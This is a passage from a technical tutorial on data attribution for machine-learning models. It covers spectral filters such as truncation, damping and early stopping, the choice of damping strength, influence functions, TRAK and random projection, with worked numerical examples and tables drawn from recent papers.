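| Truncation to rank 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Damping, λ = 0.01 | 0.450, 0.545 | 0.446, 0.550 |
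| 250 gradient steps | 0.453, 0.548 | 0.448, 0.553 |

Gradient descent covers 80% of the distance along the strong direction in its first step, but it would need about 35,000 steps to get halfway along the weak direction. A model trained for 250 steps therefore has the coefficients 0.453 and 0.548, and the exact least-squares coefficients would be wrong for it. Damping comes close to the right answer for this model because its filter resembles the one that training applied.

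The methods differ most in the middle of the spectrum. The table below compares them for directions of different strength. Truncation keeps directions with σ² ≥ λ, and early stopping takes many small steps with ηt = 1/λ.

| σ²/λ | Truncation | Damping | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.909 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.632 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.091 | 0.095 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

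None of these filters makes the coefficients sparse. Boutsidis (2012), in *On Truncated-SVD-like Sparse Solutions to Least-Squares Problems of Arbitrary Dimensions*, points out that a truncated solution can use every column of the matrix. In attribution the columns are training examples, so almost every example gets a non-zero score. The paper's algorithm instead selects a limited set of columns, without looking at the target vector, and solves the problem with those alone. For rank k and a tolerance ε below ½, it selects 9k/ε² columns, rounded up, which is 563 examples when k = 10 and ε = 0.4.

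The guarantee for this sparse solution is weak when many singular directions lie beyond the k-th. The error in reconstructing the query x can exceed that of truncated SVD by up to (1 + ε)‖x‖ · r, where r = √(∑_{i>k} σᵢ²) / σₖ and the sum runs over the singular values that truncation drops. If r is above 1, the allowed extra error is larger than the norm of the query.

### Bias and variance

Regularisation reduces the error caused by noise and adds a systematic error, or *bias*. To compare the two, suppose that the labels follow a true linear rule with parameters θ*, plus independent noise with standard deviation s. Let cⱼ = vⱼᵀθ* be the part of the true parameters that lies along vⱼ. The expected squared error of the fitted parameters along vⱼ is then

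(1 − φⱼ)²cⱼ² + φⱼ²s²/σⱼ².

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Setting φⱼ = 1 removes the bias but leaves a variance of s²/σⱼ², which is very large when σⱼ is small. The variance falls to zero if φⱼ = 0, but the estimate then omits the true rule's entire component in that direction.

Truncation therefore improves the estimate along vⱼ if σⱼ|cⱼ|, the size of the signal that direction j contributes to the training labels, is less than the noise level s.

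In the near-duplicate example with the rule y = x₁ + 2x₂ and noise of 0.1, the exact solution has no bias and a standard deviation of 1.35. Rank-1 truncation predicts about 1.01 on average when the true value is 1.2, so its bias is −0.19. Its standard deviation is 0.07 and its root-mean-square error is 0.20, about a seventh of the exact solution's error. Damping and early stopping do almost equally well. Truncation does worse than the exact solution if the true rule depends strongly on the second input. With y = x₁ + 20x₂, its bias is about −1.9, which is larger in magnitude than the noise it removes. The two errors are equal when the true parameters have a component of about 14 along the weak direction.

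Minimising the squared error over φⱼ gives the best possible filter:

φⱼ = σⱼ² / (σⱼ² + s²/cⱼ²).

This is damping with a different constant for each direction. If the true parameters are equally large in every direction, a single λ = s²/c² is best. If they lie almost entirely in the top k directions, truncation is better because it removes the noise in all the other directions and leaves the top k unbiased, whereas damping slightly shrinks even the strongest direction.

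A filter multiplies an error along direction j by φⱼ/σⱼ. Truncation limits this factor to at most 1/σₖ, and damping limits it to at most 1/(2√λ), which it reaches at σⱼ = √λ. With λ = 0.01, damping multiplies an error by at most 5, compared with 141 for the exact solution in the example.

### Effective dimension

Truncation uses exactly k directions. Damping reduces every direction by some amount, so counting takes a different form. The *effective dimension* is the sum of the filter factors:

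σ₁²/(σ₁² + λ) + … + σᵣ²/(σᵣ² + λ).

Each direction adds between 0 and 1 to the effective dimension, almost 1 if damping leaves it intact and almost 0 if damping nearly removes it. In the near-duplicate example, the two directions contribute 0.995 and 0.005 at λ = 0.01, for an effective dimension of 1.00. Lowering λ to 0.0001 raises the effective dimension to 1.33, and it approaches 2 as λ goes to zero.

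The effective dimension also equals the sum of the training examples' leverages in a damped regression. Damping lowers the effective dimension, so it also lowers the average leverage. This reduces the gap between the infinitesimal influence of an example and the exact effect of removing it.

The effective dimension can differ from the number of eigenvalues above λ. Suppose the j-th eigenvalue of XᵀX is 1/j² and λ is 0.0001. One hundred eigenvalues are at least as large as λ, but the effective dimension is about 157 if the list is long. Roughly half of it comes from eigenvalues below λ, each of which contributes less than 1/2. When a spectrum has such a long tail, damping retains far more of the tail than truncation at the same threshold does.

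### How stable is a truncated solution?

After truncation, the ratio σ₁/σₖ takes over the role of the condition number. To make this precise, let Xₖ be the rank-k truncation of the training rows and X̃ₖ the truncation computed from slightly inaccurate rows. Let E = X̃ₖ − Xₖ, let ‖E‖ be its largest singular value, and write ρ = ‖E‖/σₖ. Split the query into the part x_in that lies in the k kept directions and the part x_out that does not. If ρ is below 1, the coefficients aₖ and ãₖ from the two truncations satisfy

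‖ãₖ − aₖ‖ / ‖aₖ‖ ≤ (ρ/(1 − ρ)) × (1 + (σ₁/σₖ) × ‖x_out‖/‖x_in‖) + ρ.

Suppose σ₁/σₖ = 10, ρ = 0.01, and the parts of the query inside and outside the kept directions, x_in and x_out, are equally long. Then the coefficients can change by at most 12%. The singular values below σₖ do not appear in the bound, however small they are.

Boutsidis and Magdon-Ismail quote the bound with ‖x‖ in place of ‖x_in‖, which makes it too small when the kept directions capture little of the query. For example, a single training row (1, 0) and the query (0.01, 1) give a coefficient of 0.01. Changing the row to (1, 0.01) doubles the coefficient to 0.02. Their bound on this change is only about 3%, while the bound above is 103%. So even a perfectly conditioned problem can give unstable coefficients if the query is mostly outside the span of the kept directions.

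The bound is also limited because E is the difference between the two truncated matrices, which can be large even if the original matrices are almost the same. For example, if the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 0.999) and we keep one direction, the coefficients for the query (1, 1) are 1 and 0. If the second row becomes (0, 1.001), truncation keeps the other direction and the coefficients become 0 and 0.999. A change of 0.002 in one entry moved all the credit from one example to the other. Damping has no such jump because its filter factors vary smoothly with σ.

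To avoid this, k should fall at a gap in the spectrum, where σₖ₊₁ is clearly smaller than σₖ. A gap also makes the truncation easier to compute. Boutsidis and Magdon-Ismail analyse a fast algorithm that starts from random directions and multiplies them repeatedly by the matrix and its transpose, so that the directions with the largest singular values dominate. Suppose the matrix has 1,000 columns and σ₁/σₖ = 10, and we want a probability of about 97.6% that the fitting error exceeds that of exact truncation by at most 1% of the target vector's length. Their condition then requires 17 repetitions if σₖ₊₁ is half of σₖ, but 1,155 if it is 99% of σₖ.

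Zhao and Serkh (2023), in *On the Approximation of Singular Functions by Series of Non-integer Powers*, prove a different kind of bound that needs no gap. It allows errors in both the matrix and the target. In terms of attribution, suppose there are at least as many parameters as examples and some coefficients c rebuild the query exactly. We keep the singular values of the inaccurate matrix that are at least ε, and the error in the matrix is smaller than ε/2. If the query has an error of length δ, the truncated coefficients rebuild the true query to within

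5ε‖c‖ + 1.5δ,

and their length is at most 3‖c‖ + δ/ε. The bound does not limit the distance between the truncated coefficients and c. Truncation can therefore give an accurate reconstruction of the query without giving the right credit to each example. This is enough for someone who only needs the prediction, but attribution uses the individual coefficients.

### Choosing the damping strength

The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the curvature matrix. Some papers sum the curvature over the n training examples and others average it. When n = 50,000, a damping of 0.001 on the average is equivalent to 50 on the sum. Rescaling the gradients also matters. If we multiply them all by 10, the eigenvalues grow by a factor of 100, so a fixed λ is a hundredth as large relative to them as before.

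A common rule of thumb avoids this by setting λ to 0.1 times the mean eigenvalue of the curvature matrix. The filter factors then stay the same when the gradients change scale. In the near-duplicate example, the mean eigenvalue is about 1, so λ is 0.1 and the coefficients become 0.47 and 0.48.

The rule has a weakness when a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest. Suppose 10 eigenvalues equal 100 and 990 equal 0.01. The mean is about 1, so λ is about 0.1. Damping leaves the 10 strong directions almost intact and multiplies each weak one by 0.09, but the 990 weak directions together still contribute 89 of the effective dimension of 99. The rule also depends on how many parameters we count. Adding parameters with zero gradients leaves the problem unchanged but lowers the mean eigenvalue and therefore λ.

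Tuning λ by the LDS requires a new set of retrained models for each new model and dataset, though the same set can be used for every value of λ. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how much settings like λ matter. They tested several attribution methods on a small network for handwritten digits, a ResNet-9 image classifier and the language model GPT2. They varied one or two settings at a time, kept the others at their default values, and computed the LDS with 50 retrained models.

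The defaults for λ in the original papers ranged from 0 for TRAK to 0.01 for a version of influence functions that solves for the inverse using conjugate gradients. With that version, raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS in one setting. The best λ differed between datasets and models.

The best λ also depended on other settings, such as the number of dimensions TRAK keeps when it compresses gradients by random projection. TRAK's developers had found that keeping more dimensions could lower the LDS, which Wang and colleagues attribute to insufficient damping. With 8,192 dimensions, TRAK performed poorly at low λ, but after tuning λ, more dimensions gave a higher LDS. More dimensions probably require more damping because the larger projected curvature matrix is closer to singular. Comparing two dimensions at the same λ can therefore favour the one that would give a lower LDS if λ were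 tuned for each.

#### Selection without retraining

Wang and colleagues then propose a way to choose λ using only the model trained on all the data. They estimate the curvature with the matrix F, the average over training examples of gᵢgᵢᵀ, where gᵢ is the gradient of example i's loss. Let q be the gradient of the model's output on a query. For m = 1, 2 and 3, they compute

tₘ = qᵀ(F + λI)⁻ᵐFq,

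and combine the three numbers into an indicator,

ξ = t₂ / √(t₁t₃).

Damped inversion multiplies direction j by 1/(μⱼ + λ), where μⱼ is the corresponding eigenvalue of F. The indicator is a weighted mean of these multipliers divided by their weighted root mean square. Direction j has weight μⱼqⱼ²/(μⱼ + λ), where qⱼ is the component of q along it. The indicator lies between 0 and 1. A value near 0 means that a few directions with small eigenvalues have far larger multipliers than the rest. A value near 1 means that the multipliers with substantial weight are similar, so the inverse mostly just rescales the gradients.

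The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a list of candidate values for λ and a set of test examples to use as queries.
2. For each candidate, compute ξ for every query and take the average.
3. Select the candidate whose average is closest to 0.5.

We can try this on the near-duplicate example, with XᵀX as the curvature matrix and (1, 0.1) as the only query. The indicator is 0.05 at λ = 0.001, 0.60 at 0.01 and 0.999 at 0.1. It reaches 0.5 at about λ = 0.008, close to the damping of 0.01 used above.

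The indicator is based on how the LDS changes as λ grows. To make the LDS differentiable, Wang and colleagues replace the rank correlation with an ordinary correlation over all subsets of a given size. They prove that this correlation rises with λ whenever a second quantity, also scaled to lie between 0 and 1, exceeds ξ. They also show that some damping is better than none, because the correlation rises as λ increases from zero. This second result depends on assumptions that they acknowledge do not always strictly hold.

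The second quantity depends on the outputs of retrained models, and the procedure is meant to avoid retraining. Wang and colleagues replace it with the constant 0.5 because that value worked in their experiments. They report that 0.4 and 0.6 work about as well, since ξ changes quickly with λ in that range.

They tested the procedure in six settings:

- logistic regression on handwritten digits, with the full gradients and with 512 projected dimensions;
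- a small neural network on the same digits, with 512 and 4,096 projected dimensions;
- a ResNet-9 on images from two classes, with 4,096 dimensions;
- a transformer trained on piano music, also with 4,096 dimensions.

The method for selecting λ was applied to both TRAK and influence functions based on F in each setting. The selected λ generally gave a much higher LDS than no damping, and often came close to the best LDS on the curve of LDS against λ. These curves had similar shapes when the retraining subsets held 25%, 50% or 75% of the data.

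For comparison, they set λ to the eigenvalue of F at a fixed position in the spectrum, such as the median or the 90% quantile. No single position worked consistently. They did not test the rule based on the mean eigenvalue, but this result is a reason to doubt that any fixed rule of this kind works everywhere.

The evidence for the procedure is encouraging but limited. The constant 0.5 comes from the same six settings used to test it, and none of them involves a text model. The LDS also depends only on ranks, so it cannot be used to detect when λ makes the scores too small. As λ grows, (F + λI)⁻¹ approaches I/λ, and the scores approach plain inner products of gradients divided by λ. The scores therefore shrink towards zero while the LDS approaches a constant.

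### Damping as a localised posterior

So far, damping has been a way to control errors. It also has a statistical meaning, which Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*. Instead of a single trained model, they consider a probability distribution over parameters near the trained model θ̂. The density at θ is proportional to

exp(−Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖²),

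where ℓᵢ is the loss on training example i. The first term favours parameters that fit the data. The second favours parameters close to θ̂, and γ sets how strongly. In Bayesian statistics, a distribution that combines the data with a preference of this kind is a *posterior*, and this one is *localised* because it concentrates around θ̂.

The influence of example i on an output h is then the rate at which the average of h over this distribution changes as the example's weight increases. A standard identity from statistical physics gives this rate as a covariance:

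−Cov(ℓᵢ(θ), h(θ)).

If parameters that give example i a low loss ℓᵢ also tend to give a high output h, the covariance is negative and the example's influence on the output is positive. We can estimate the covariance without inverting a matrix by drawing parameters from the distribution and measuring ℓᵢ and h for each draw.

The connection with damping appears when we approximate the log density by a quadratic around θ̂, assuming that θ̂ is a local minimum of the training loss. Let H be the Hessian of the summed loss. The distribution becomes a Gaussian with centre θ̂ and covariance matrix (H + γI)⁻¹. To leading order, the influence is

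−∇h(θ̂)ᵀ(H + γI)⁻¹∇ℓᵢ(θ̂),

which is the damped infinitesimal influence with λ = γ. For the prediction of a linear model with half the squared error as its loss, the formula is exact. In general there are further terms, the next of which involves the second derivatives of ℓᵢ and h.

In this reading, damping sets how far the parameters may plausibly lie from θ̂ in directions that the data leave undetermined. The variance along an eigendirection of H with eigenvalue μ is 1/(μ + γ). In the near-duplicate example without damping, the standard deviation is 0.7 along the strong direction and 141 along the weak one. With γ = 0.01, the first hardly changes and the second falls to 10. The filter factor μ/(μ + γ) is the fraction of the total precision (the inverse of the variance) that comes from the data. The effective dimension is the sum of these fractions, and so roughly the number of directions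 that the data determine.

The penalty in this distribution pulls the parameters towards θ̂, while the ridge penalty in ordinary regression pulls them towards zero. Both add the same constant to the eigenvalues, but only the ridge penalty changes the trained model. If training did not include a penalty around θ̂, the damped score does not exactly match the effect of slightly changing an example's weight and fully retraining.

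The Bayesian reading explains what γ means but does not determine its value. Kreer and colleagues say they lack a rigorous understanding of how to choose it. They sample with noisy gradient steps that include the pull towards θ̂, and multiply the loss term by a constant β. Dividing γ by nβ gives the equivalent damping for an averaged Hessian. In the settings they list, this ratio ranges from 3.5 for a language model to 100 for an image classifier.

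Kreer and colleagues varied γ from 1,000 to 100,000 and nβ from 100 to 3,000 on a ResNet-9 classifier. The LDS stayed stable as long as they discarded the first 100 draws and the sampler's loss had settled. When fine-tuning a language model with 14 million parameters, however, they found that the LDS depended strongly on the sampling settings. The best value after a wide search was 0.11, compared with 0.20 for plain inner products of gradients, which use no curvature matrix. They blame the difficulty of sampling in language models and expect better samplers to close the gap.

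## Treating a trained network as a linear model

In linear regression, every attribution formula uses the training inputs, because the prediction is the input multiplied by the parameters. A neural network's output is nonlinear in its parameters but approximately linear close to the trained parameters θ̂, so the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters can replace the input in these formulas.

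### Gradients as inputs

Let fᵢ(θ) be the network's output on training example i, and let jᵢ be the gradient of fᵢ at θ̂. The first-order expansion of fᵢ around θ̂ is a linear model whose input for example i is jᵢ. In this section, the rows of the gradient matrix G are the gradients jᵢ. Let q be the gradient of the output on the query. If the loss is half the squared error, the linear regression results apply with jᵢ in place of xᵢ and q in place of x. The reconstruction coefficients are aᵢ = qᵀ(GᵀG)⁺jᵢ, and the infinitesimal influence is aᵢeᵢ, where eᵢ is the trained network's error on example i.

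An expansion around the trained parameters θ̂ only has to describe how the end point of training moves when the data change slightly, whereas one around the initial parameters has to describe the whole course of training. Expanding around θ̂ still assumes that a retrained network would end up near θ̂, which is doubtful because two runs with different random seeds can end far apart.

### The influence function

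For other losses, we start from the condition that training has reached a minimum. Let ℓᵢ(θ) be the loss on example i, gᵢ its gradient at θ̂, and H the Hessian of the summed training loss. With weights wᵢ on the examples, the trained parameters satisfy

w₁∇ℓ₁(θ) + … + wₙ∇ℓₙ(θ) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to wᵢ, with all the weights at 1, gives gᵢ + H(dθ/dwᵢ) = 0. The parameters therefore change at the rate −H⁻¹gᵢ, and the output on the query changes at the rate

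τᵢ = −qᵀH⁻¹gᵢ.

This is the *influence function*. Extra weight on example i pushes the parameters along −gᵢ, and multiplying by H⁻¹ gives the resulting displacement. The displacement is large in directions where the loss curves little, because moving that way barely raises the total loss on the other examples. Many papers, including *TRAK*, print the formula without the minus sign, which gives the effect of lowering the weight. When the loss is half the squared error, gᵢ equals −eᵢjᵢ, so the two minus signs cancel and τᵢ has the same form as aᵢeᵢ.

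### The Gauss-Newton matrix

The Hessian of a network with ten million parameters has 10¹⁴ entries, and it may have negative eigenvalues. The chain rule splits it into two sums:

H = Σᵢ ℓᵢ″jᵢjᵢᵀ + Σᵢ ℓᵢ′∇²fᵢ.

Here ℓᵢ′ and ℓᵢ″ are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the output. The first sum is the *Gauss-Newton matrix*. We can write it as GᵀRG, where R is a diagonal matrix that holds the ℓᵢ″, and for half the squared error it is GᵀG. The second sum contains the curvature of the network. A linear model has no such curvature, so GᵀRG is exactly the Hessian of the linearised network's training loss at θ̂.

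We can compare the two matrices using a model with one parameter, θ, that outputs θ on the first training example and θ² on the second. With half the squared error as the loss, the training loss has zero slope at θ = 1 for each pair of labels below.

| Labels | Hessian at θ = 1 | Gauss-Newton value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.02 and 0.99 | 5.02 | 5 |
| 3 and 0 | 7 | 5 |
| −5 and 4 | −1 | 5 |

The values almost agree when the model fits its labels well. In the last row, θ = 1 is a maximum of the loss, so the Hessian would give every score the wrong sign. The Gauss-Newton matrix has no negative eigenvalues when the loss is convex in the model's output, and *TRAK* cites this as the reason earlier work preferred that matrix.

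### Flat minima

The usual derivation assumes that the training loss has a single minimum and that training finds it. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) calls such assumptions unrealistic for deep learning. If training stops early, the weighted gradients do not sum to zero, and the derivation fails at its first step. If the minimum is flat in some directions, H has zero eigenvalues and no inverse.

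A model that outputs θ₁θ₂ for every query shows how a flat minimum affects the scores. If we fit it to the labels 1, 3, 5 and 11 from the first section, every point with θ₁θ₂ = 5 is a minimum, so one training run might end at (1, 5) and another at (5, 1). With the pseudoinverse in place of H⁻¹, the influence of the label 11 on the output is 1.5 at both points, which matches the earlier result for this dataset. If we measure θ₁ instead of the output, the influence of the same label is 0.29 at the first point and 0.06 at the second. The flat direction causes no problem if the measured quantity stays constant along it. Otherwise, the score depends on where the run ended, and using the pseudoinverse means assuming that the parameters would not move along the flat direction.

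### Influence functions as a limit of training

Mlodozeniec and colleagues justify influence functions without assuming that the training loss has a unique minimum. They treat a trained model as a random draw from a distribution over models. *Distributional* attribution measures how this distribution changes when we change the training data.

Their argument starts from *unrolled differentiation*, which differentiates through every training step. Consider gradient descent on the summed loss with step size η, and let sₜ be the rate at which the parameters after t steps change with wᵢ. Differentiating one update gives

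sₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ)sₜ − ηgᵢ(θₜ),

where Hₜ is the Hessian at θₜ. The last term is the direct effect of example i on this step, and the first carries forward its effect on earlier steps. When training uses small batches, the last term appears only in steps whose batch contains example i. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that we can compute this recursion alongside training, so its memory use does not grow with the number of steps. It does need a separate vector sₜ, as large as the network, for each training example.

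Close to a minimum, H and gᵢ hardly change. Starting from s₀ = 0, the component of sₜ along an eigendirection of H with eigenvalue μ is then

−c(1 − (1 − ημ)ᵗ)/μ,

where c is the component of gᵢ along that direction. The factor in brackets is the filter factor of early stopping. What happens in a long run depends on μ:

- If μ is positive and η is small enough, the component approaches −c/μ, as in the influence function.
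- If μ is zero, the component is −cηt, which grows without limit unless c is zero.
- If μ is negative, as it is in some directions at a saddle point, the component grows exponentially unless c is zero.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a general version for stochastic gradient descent on losses that need not be convex. Suppose the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and the parameters converge to a possibly flat local minimum. Then the unrolled response converges to the influence function with the pseudoinverse, plus a component in the flat directions that depends on the history of the run. The proof also assumes that gᵢ has no component in the flat directions, the non-zero eigenvalues stay away from zero, and gradient descent approaches the minimum fast enough.

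The condition on gᵢ holds for flat directions that come from a symmetry of the network, such as the one in the θ₁θ₂ model, because each example's loss is constant along them. It also holds when a network fits every example exactly, since every gᵢ is then zero. The influence scores are then also all zero, as they were for interpolating linear regression.

In a test on a small regression dataset about concrete, the changes predicted by influence functions had a correlation of about 90% with those predicted by unrolled differentiation late in training. The correlation was higher with smaller step sizes. The gradient of the measured output had a tiny component in the flat directions, so the part that influence functions omit barely affected the predictions.

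A second argument treats the trained parameters as random, with a probability density proportional to exp(−βL(θ)), where L is the training loss. For large β, the density concentrates on the global minima. Reweighting a training example changes this density. Among smooth maps that shift every parameter setting slightly, shifting by the influence function most accurately transforms the original density into the new one, up to second-order terms. The proof assumes that the reweighted example has the same loss at every global minimum, which excludes examples that some minima fit better than others.

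On this account, an influence function shifts each trained model to a plausible retrained model, but it need not predict the result of retraining with the same seed. Removing one example can change the order of later batches, and small differences early in training can lead to a distant minimum. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested this on an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, by removing the 5,000 training images whose removal should lower validation loss most. Choosing the images by their average influence scores over ten seeds improved test accuracy more, on average, than choosing them separately for each seed.

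The distribution of predictions across training runs can also change while its average stays almost the same. In an artificial regression problem with one input, removing one data point moved the average prediction most, while removing another moved it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. A score that measures only the change in the average prediction would rank the second point too low.

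### TRAK

Park and colleagues designed TRAK for classifiers. It reduces a network to a logistic regression on its gradients, then applies the one-step formula for removing an example. The algorithm has five steps.

1. **Choose an output function and linearise it.** If p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, the output is f = log(p/(1 − p)). The usual training loss, −log p, then equals log(1 + exp(−f)), which is the loss of a logistic regression in which every label is 1. Replacing f by its first-order expansion around θ̂ gives a logistic regression with the gradients jᵢ as inputs.
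2. **Compress the gradients.** Multiply each gradient by a random matrix P with k rows, where k is far smaller than the number of parameters. This gives zᵢ = Pjᵢ for the training examples and z = Pq for the query. Let Z be the matrix whose rows are the zᵢ.
3. **Score each example.** Apply the one-step formula for logistic regression to the compressed gradients. Park and colleagues found that the matrix R, which here holds the values pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the leverage factor 1/(1 − hᵢ) had little effect, so they dropped both. The score becomes zᵀ(ZᵀZ)⁻¹zᵢ(1 − pᵢ).
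4. **Average over several models.** Train M models on random subsets of the training set, each with its own matrix P. Average zᵀ(ZᵀZ)⁻¹zᵢ over the models, average 1 − pᵢ separately, and multiply the two averages.
5. **Set small scores to zero.** Move every score towards zero by a fixed threshold, and replace any score smaller than the threshold by zero. Choose the threshold that gives the highest LDS on the models from step 4.

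The output function in step 1 combines all the class probabilities into a single number, which avoids treating every pair of classes as its own binary problem. With 1,000 classes, that would require about a million logistic regressions. The logarithm also makes the loss a known function of f, so only f needs linearising.

The simplified score has the same structure as the infinitesimal influence in linear regression. The factor zᵀ(ZᵀZ)⁻¹zᵢ is the reconstruction coefficient for the compressed gradients, and 1 − pᵢ is the residual. If two examples have the same coefficient, one that the model gets right with probability 0.5 scores fifty times as high as one that it gets right with probability 0.99.

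The compression in step 2 makes the method practical. For 50,000 examples and ten million parameters, the uncompressed gradients would take up 2 terabytes at 4 bytes per number. With k = 4,096, they take up about 0.8 gigabytes, and the matrix to invert has only 4,096 rows.

Step 4 reduces the effect of the random seed. Park and colleagues average the two factors separately for numerical stability. They train on subsets to handle duplicated examples better, presumably because a subset often contains only one of the copies. Checkpoints from a single training run can replace some of the separate models, which reduces computation. Step 5 relies on an earlier finding that a neural network's prediction often depends on only a few training examples.

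### What random projection preserves

Wojnowicz and colleagues had already used random projection in 2016 to find influential samples in large regressions, a method they named *influence sketching*. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) groups influence sketching with TRAK as methods that project without explicit damping.

The usual justification for projection is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that a random projection approximately preserves the distances between a fixed set of vectors. The required size k grows only with the logarithm of the number of vectors. Hu and colleagues object that influence scores also depend on the inverse of a curvature matrix. Projection changes this matrix before we invert it, and preserving distances does not control the error in the inverse.

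#### Projection without damping

Let F be the curvature matrix, and let g be a training gradient. Projection replaces the score gᵀF⁺q by

(Pg)ᵀ(PFPᵀ)⁺(Pq).

Hu and colleagues first consider gradients in the range of F, the set of all vectors that F can produce. They prove that projection preserves all scores between such gradients if and only if P maps no non-zero vector in the range to zero. This requires k to be at least the rank of F. If P maps some non-zero vector in the range to zero, the projected score of that vector with itself is zero while the true score is positive, so no bound on the relative error can hold for all pairs.

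We can check this with two parameters and P = (0.6, 0.8), which compresses each gradient to one number. With a single training gradient (1, 0) and F = GᵀG, the rank is 1, and the gradient's score with itself is 1 before projection and 0.36/0.36 = 1 after. If we add a second training gradient (0, 1), the rank rises to 2. Projection now lowers the first gradient's score with itself from 1 to 0.36 and raises its score with the second gradient from 0 to 0.48.

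In a network with more parameters than examples, the rank is usually close to the number of examples. With 50,000 training examples, an exact guarantee would therefore require k to be about 50,000, roughly 12 times the 4,096 dimensions in the calculation above.

#### Projection with damping

Damping lowers the requirement. Hu and colleagues prove that k need only be proportional to

(d + log(1/δ))/ε²,

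where d is the effective dimension of F at damping λ, δ is the allowed probability of failure and ε sets the error. Where an eigenvalue of F is much smaller than λ, the damped matrix is almost equal to λ with or without projection, so even a large relative error in the eigenvalue hardly affects the inverse. For Gaussian projections, they also construct curvature matrices for which a smaller k fails, so the dependence on d and ε cannot improve in the worst case.

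The guarantee limits the error in the damped score to ε√(gᵀF⁺g)√(qᵀF⁺q), which is weaker than it may appear because it contains undamped scores. For example, if a gradient lies along a direction with eigenvalue λ/100 and ε = 0.1, the allowed error in its score with itself is about ten times the damped score. The result is most useful for gradients that lie mainly in directions with large eigenvalues.

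#### Queries outside the range

If we build F from the training gradients, its range contains all of them but may not contain the gradient of a new query. As in linear regression, the part of the query gradient perpendicular to the range adds nothing to the true score. After projection, the parts inside and outside the range are no longer exactly perpendicular, so the outside part affects the score. For example, with the single training gradient (1, 0) and the query gradient (0, 1), the true score is 0, but projecting with P = (0.6, 0.8) gives 0.48/0.36, or about 1.33.

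Hu and colleagues bound the leakage both with and without damping. Both bounds require k to be proportional to the rank of F, so much of damping's theoretical benefit disappears for new queries. Their experiments were more encouraging. They tested two classifiers for handwritten digits and a ResNet-9 for images from two classes, each trained on 5,000 examples. With moderate damping, the effective dimension could be far below 5,000. Once k was about as large as the effective dimension, the projection error, including leakage, started to fall as the theory predicts for the damped case.

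#### Projecting each layer in two parts

A common approximation writes the curvature for a network layer as the Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other describing the gradients at its outputs. We can then project each part separately without building the large matrix P. Hu and colleagues show that guarantees of the same form still hold, but the total number of dimensions needed grows with 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε². Halving the error can therefore take sixteen times as many dimensions instead of four.

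#### Accuracy of the projection and usefulness of the scores

Hu and colleagues measure projection error by comparing projected scores with unprojected ones, so the error can be small even when both scores are poor. In their experiments, strong damping made the projection error small, but the LDS was usually highest at an intermediate λ. They recommend first choosing the λ with the highest LDS on a small validation set, using a large k, and then setting k to a multiple of the effective dimension at that λ. A multiple between 10 and 100 was enough in their experiments.

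### Which of TRAK's approximations distort the scores

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compares TRAK with the true leave-one-out effect and traces the error through linearisation, the one-step formula and projection. Its one-step formula keeps R and the factor 1/(1 − hᵢ). Its main theorems omit the averaging over models and the threshold, and they assume fewer parameters than training examples.

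The analysis covers two extreme cases. In the first, the query is the training example itself, so the influence should be large. In the second, the query is independent of the training set, so each example's influence should be small. Between these extremes, the influence and the errors are both roughly proportional to the correlation between the query and the example, as long as the correlation is strong enough.

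In both cases, linearisation can produce an error as large as the influence itself, so the scores are unreliable estimates of its size. However, the linearised influence of an example on itself is still much larger than its influence on an unrelated query.

The one-step formula adds an error of only about 1/√n times the influence, where n is the number of training examples.

Projection reduces an example's influence on itself more than its influence on an unrelated query. Compressing d parameters to k dimensions lowers the average leverage from d/n to k/n, so an example's influence on itself falls to about k/d of its original value. For an unrelated query, the squares of the n reconstruction coefficients sum to about k/n instead of d/n, so a typical coefficient falls only to about √(k/d) of its original value. If we keep a quarter of the dimensions, the first influence falls to about a quarter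 and the second to about half.

Tong and colleagues simulated a nonlinear classifier with three classes and 200 parameters. The table gives absolute values. A ratio above 1 means that even a low self-influence exceeds a high influence on an unrelated query.

| Quantity | Influence on itself, 5th percentile | Influence on an unrelated query, 95th percentile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True leave-one-out effect | 0.111 | 0.067 | 1.66 |
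| After linearisation | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| With the one-step formula | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| Projected to 150 dimensions | 0.135 | 0.096 | 1.42 |
| Projected to 100 dimensions | 0.081 | 0.073 | 1.11 |
| Projected to 50 dimensions | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.89 |
| Projected to 20 dimensions | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.42 |

Linearisation inflated these values by 60% to 80% but largely kept the order of the examples. Projection disrupted the order more, and the correlation with the true effects fell quickly as k decreased. Results on CIFAR-10 were qualitatively similar. Tong and colleagues conclude that TRAK can separate highly influential examples from weakly influential ones if k is large enough, but that it does not preserve the exact ranking of the training examples.

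It is unclear how large k must be for a modern network. Projecting ten million parameters to 4,096 dimensions leaves 0.04% of the original number, far below the 10% at which the separation failed in the simulation. But such a network usually has more parameters than training examples, so the rank of the curvature matrix is at most the number of examples. The loss is therefore probably smaller than the ratio k/d suggests. Tong and colleagues give only a preliminary analysis of this case, with a ridge penalty.

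### Diffusion models and the choice of output function

The derivation of TRAK specifies which gradients to use, but *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (Zheng, Pang et al., 2024) found that other gradients worked better. A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. During training, we add noise to an image, the network predicts the noise, and the loss is the squared distance between the predicted and actual noise. The paper takes this loss as the output to attribute, so TRAK uses the gradients of the loss as its features, and the factor that was 1 − pᵢ for classifiers becomes 1.

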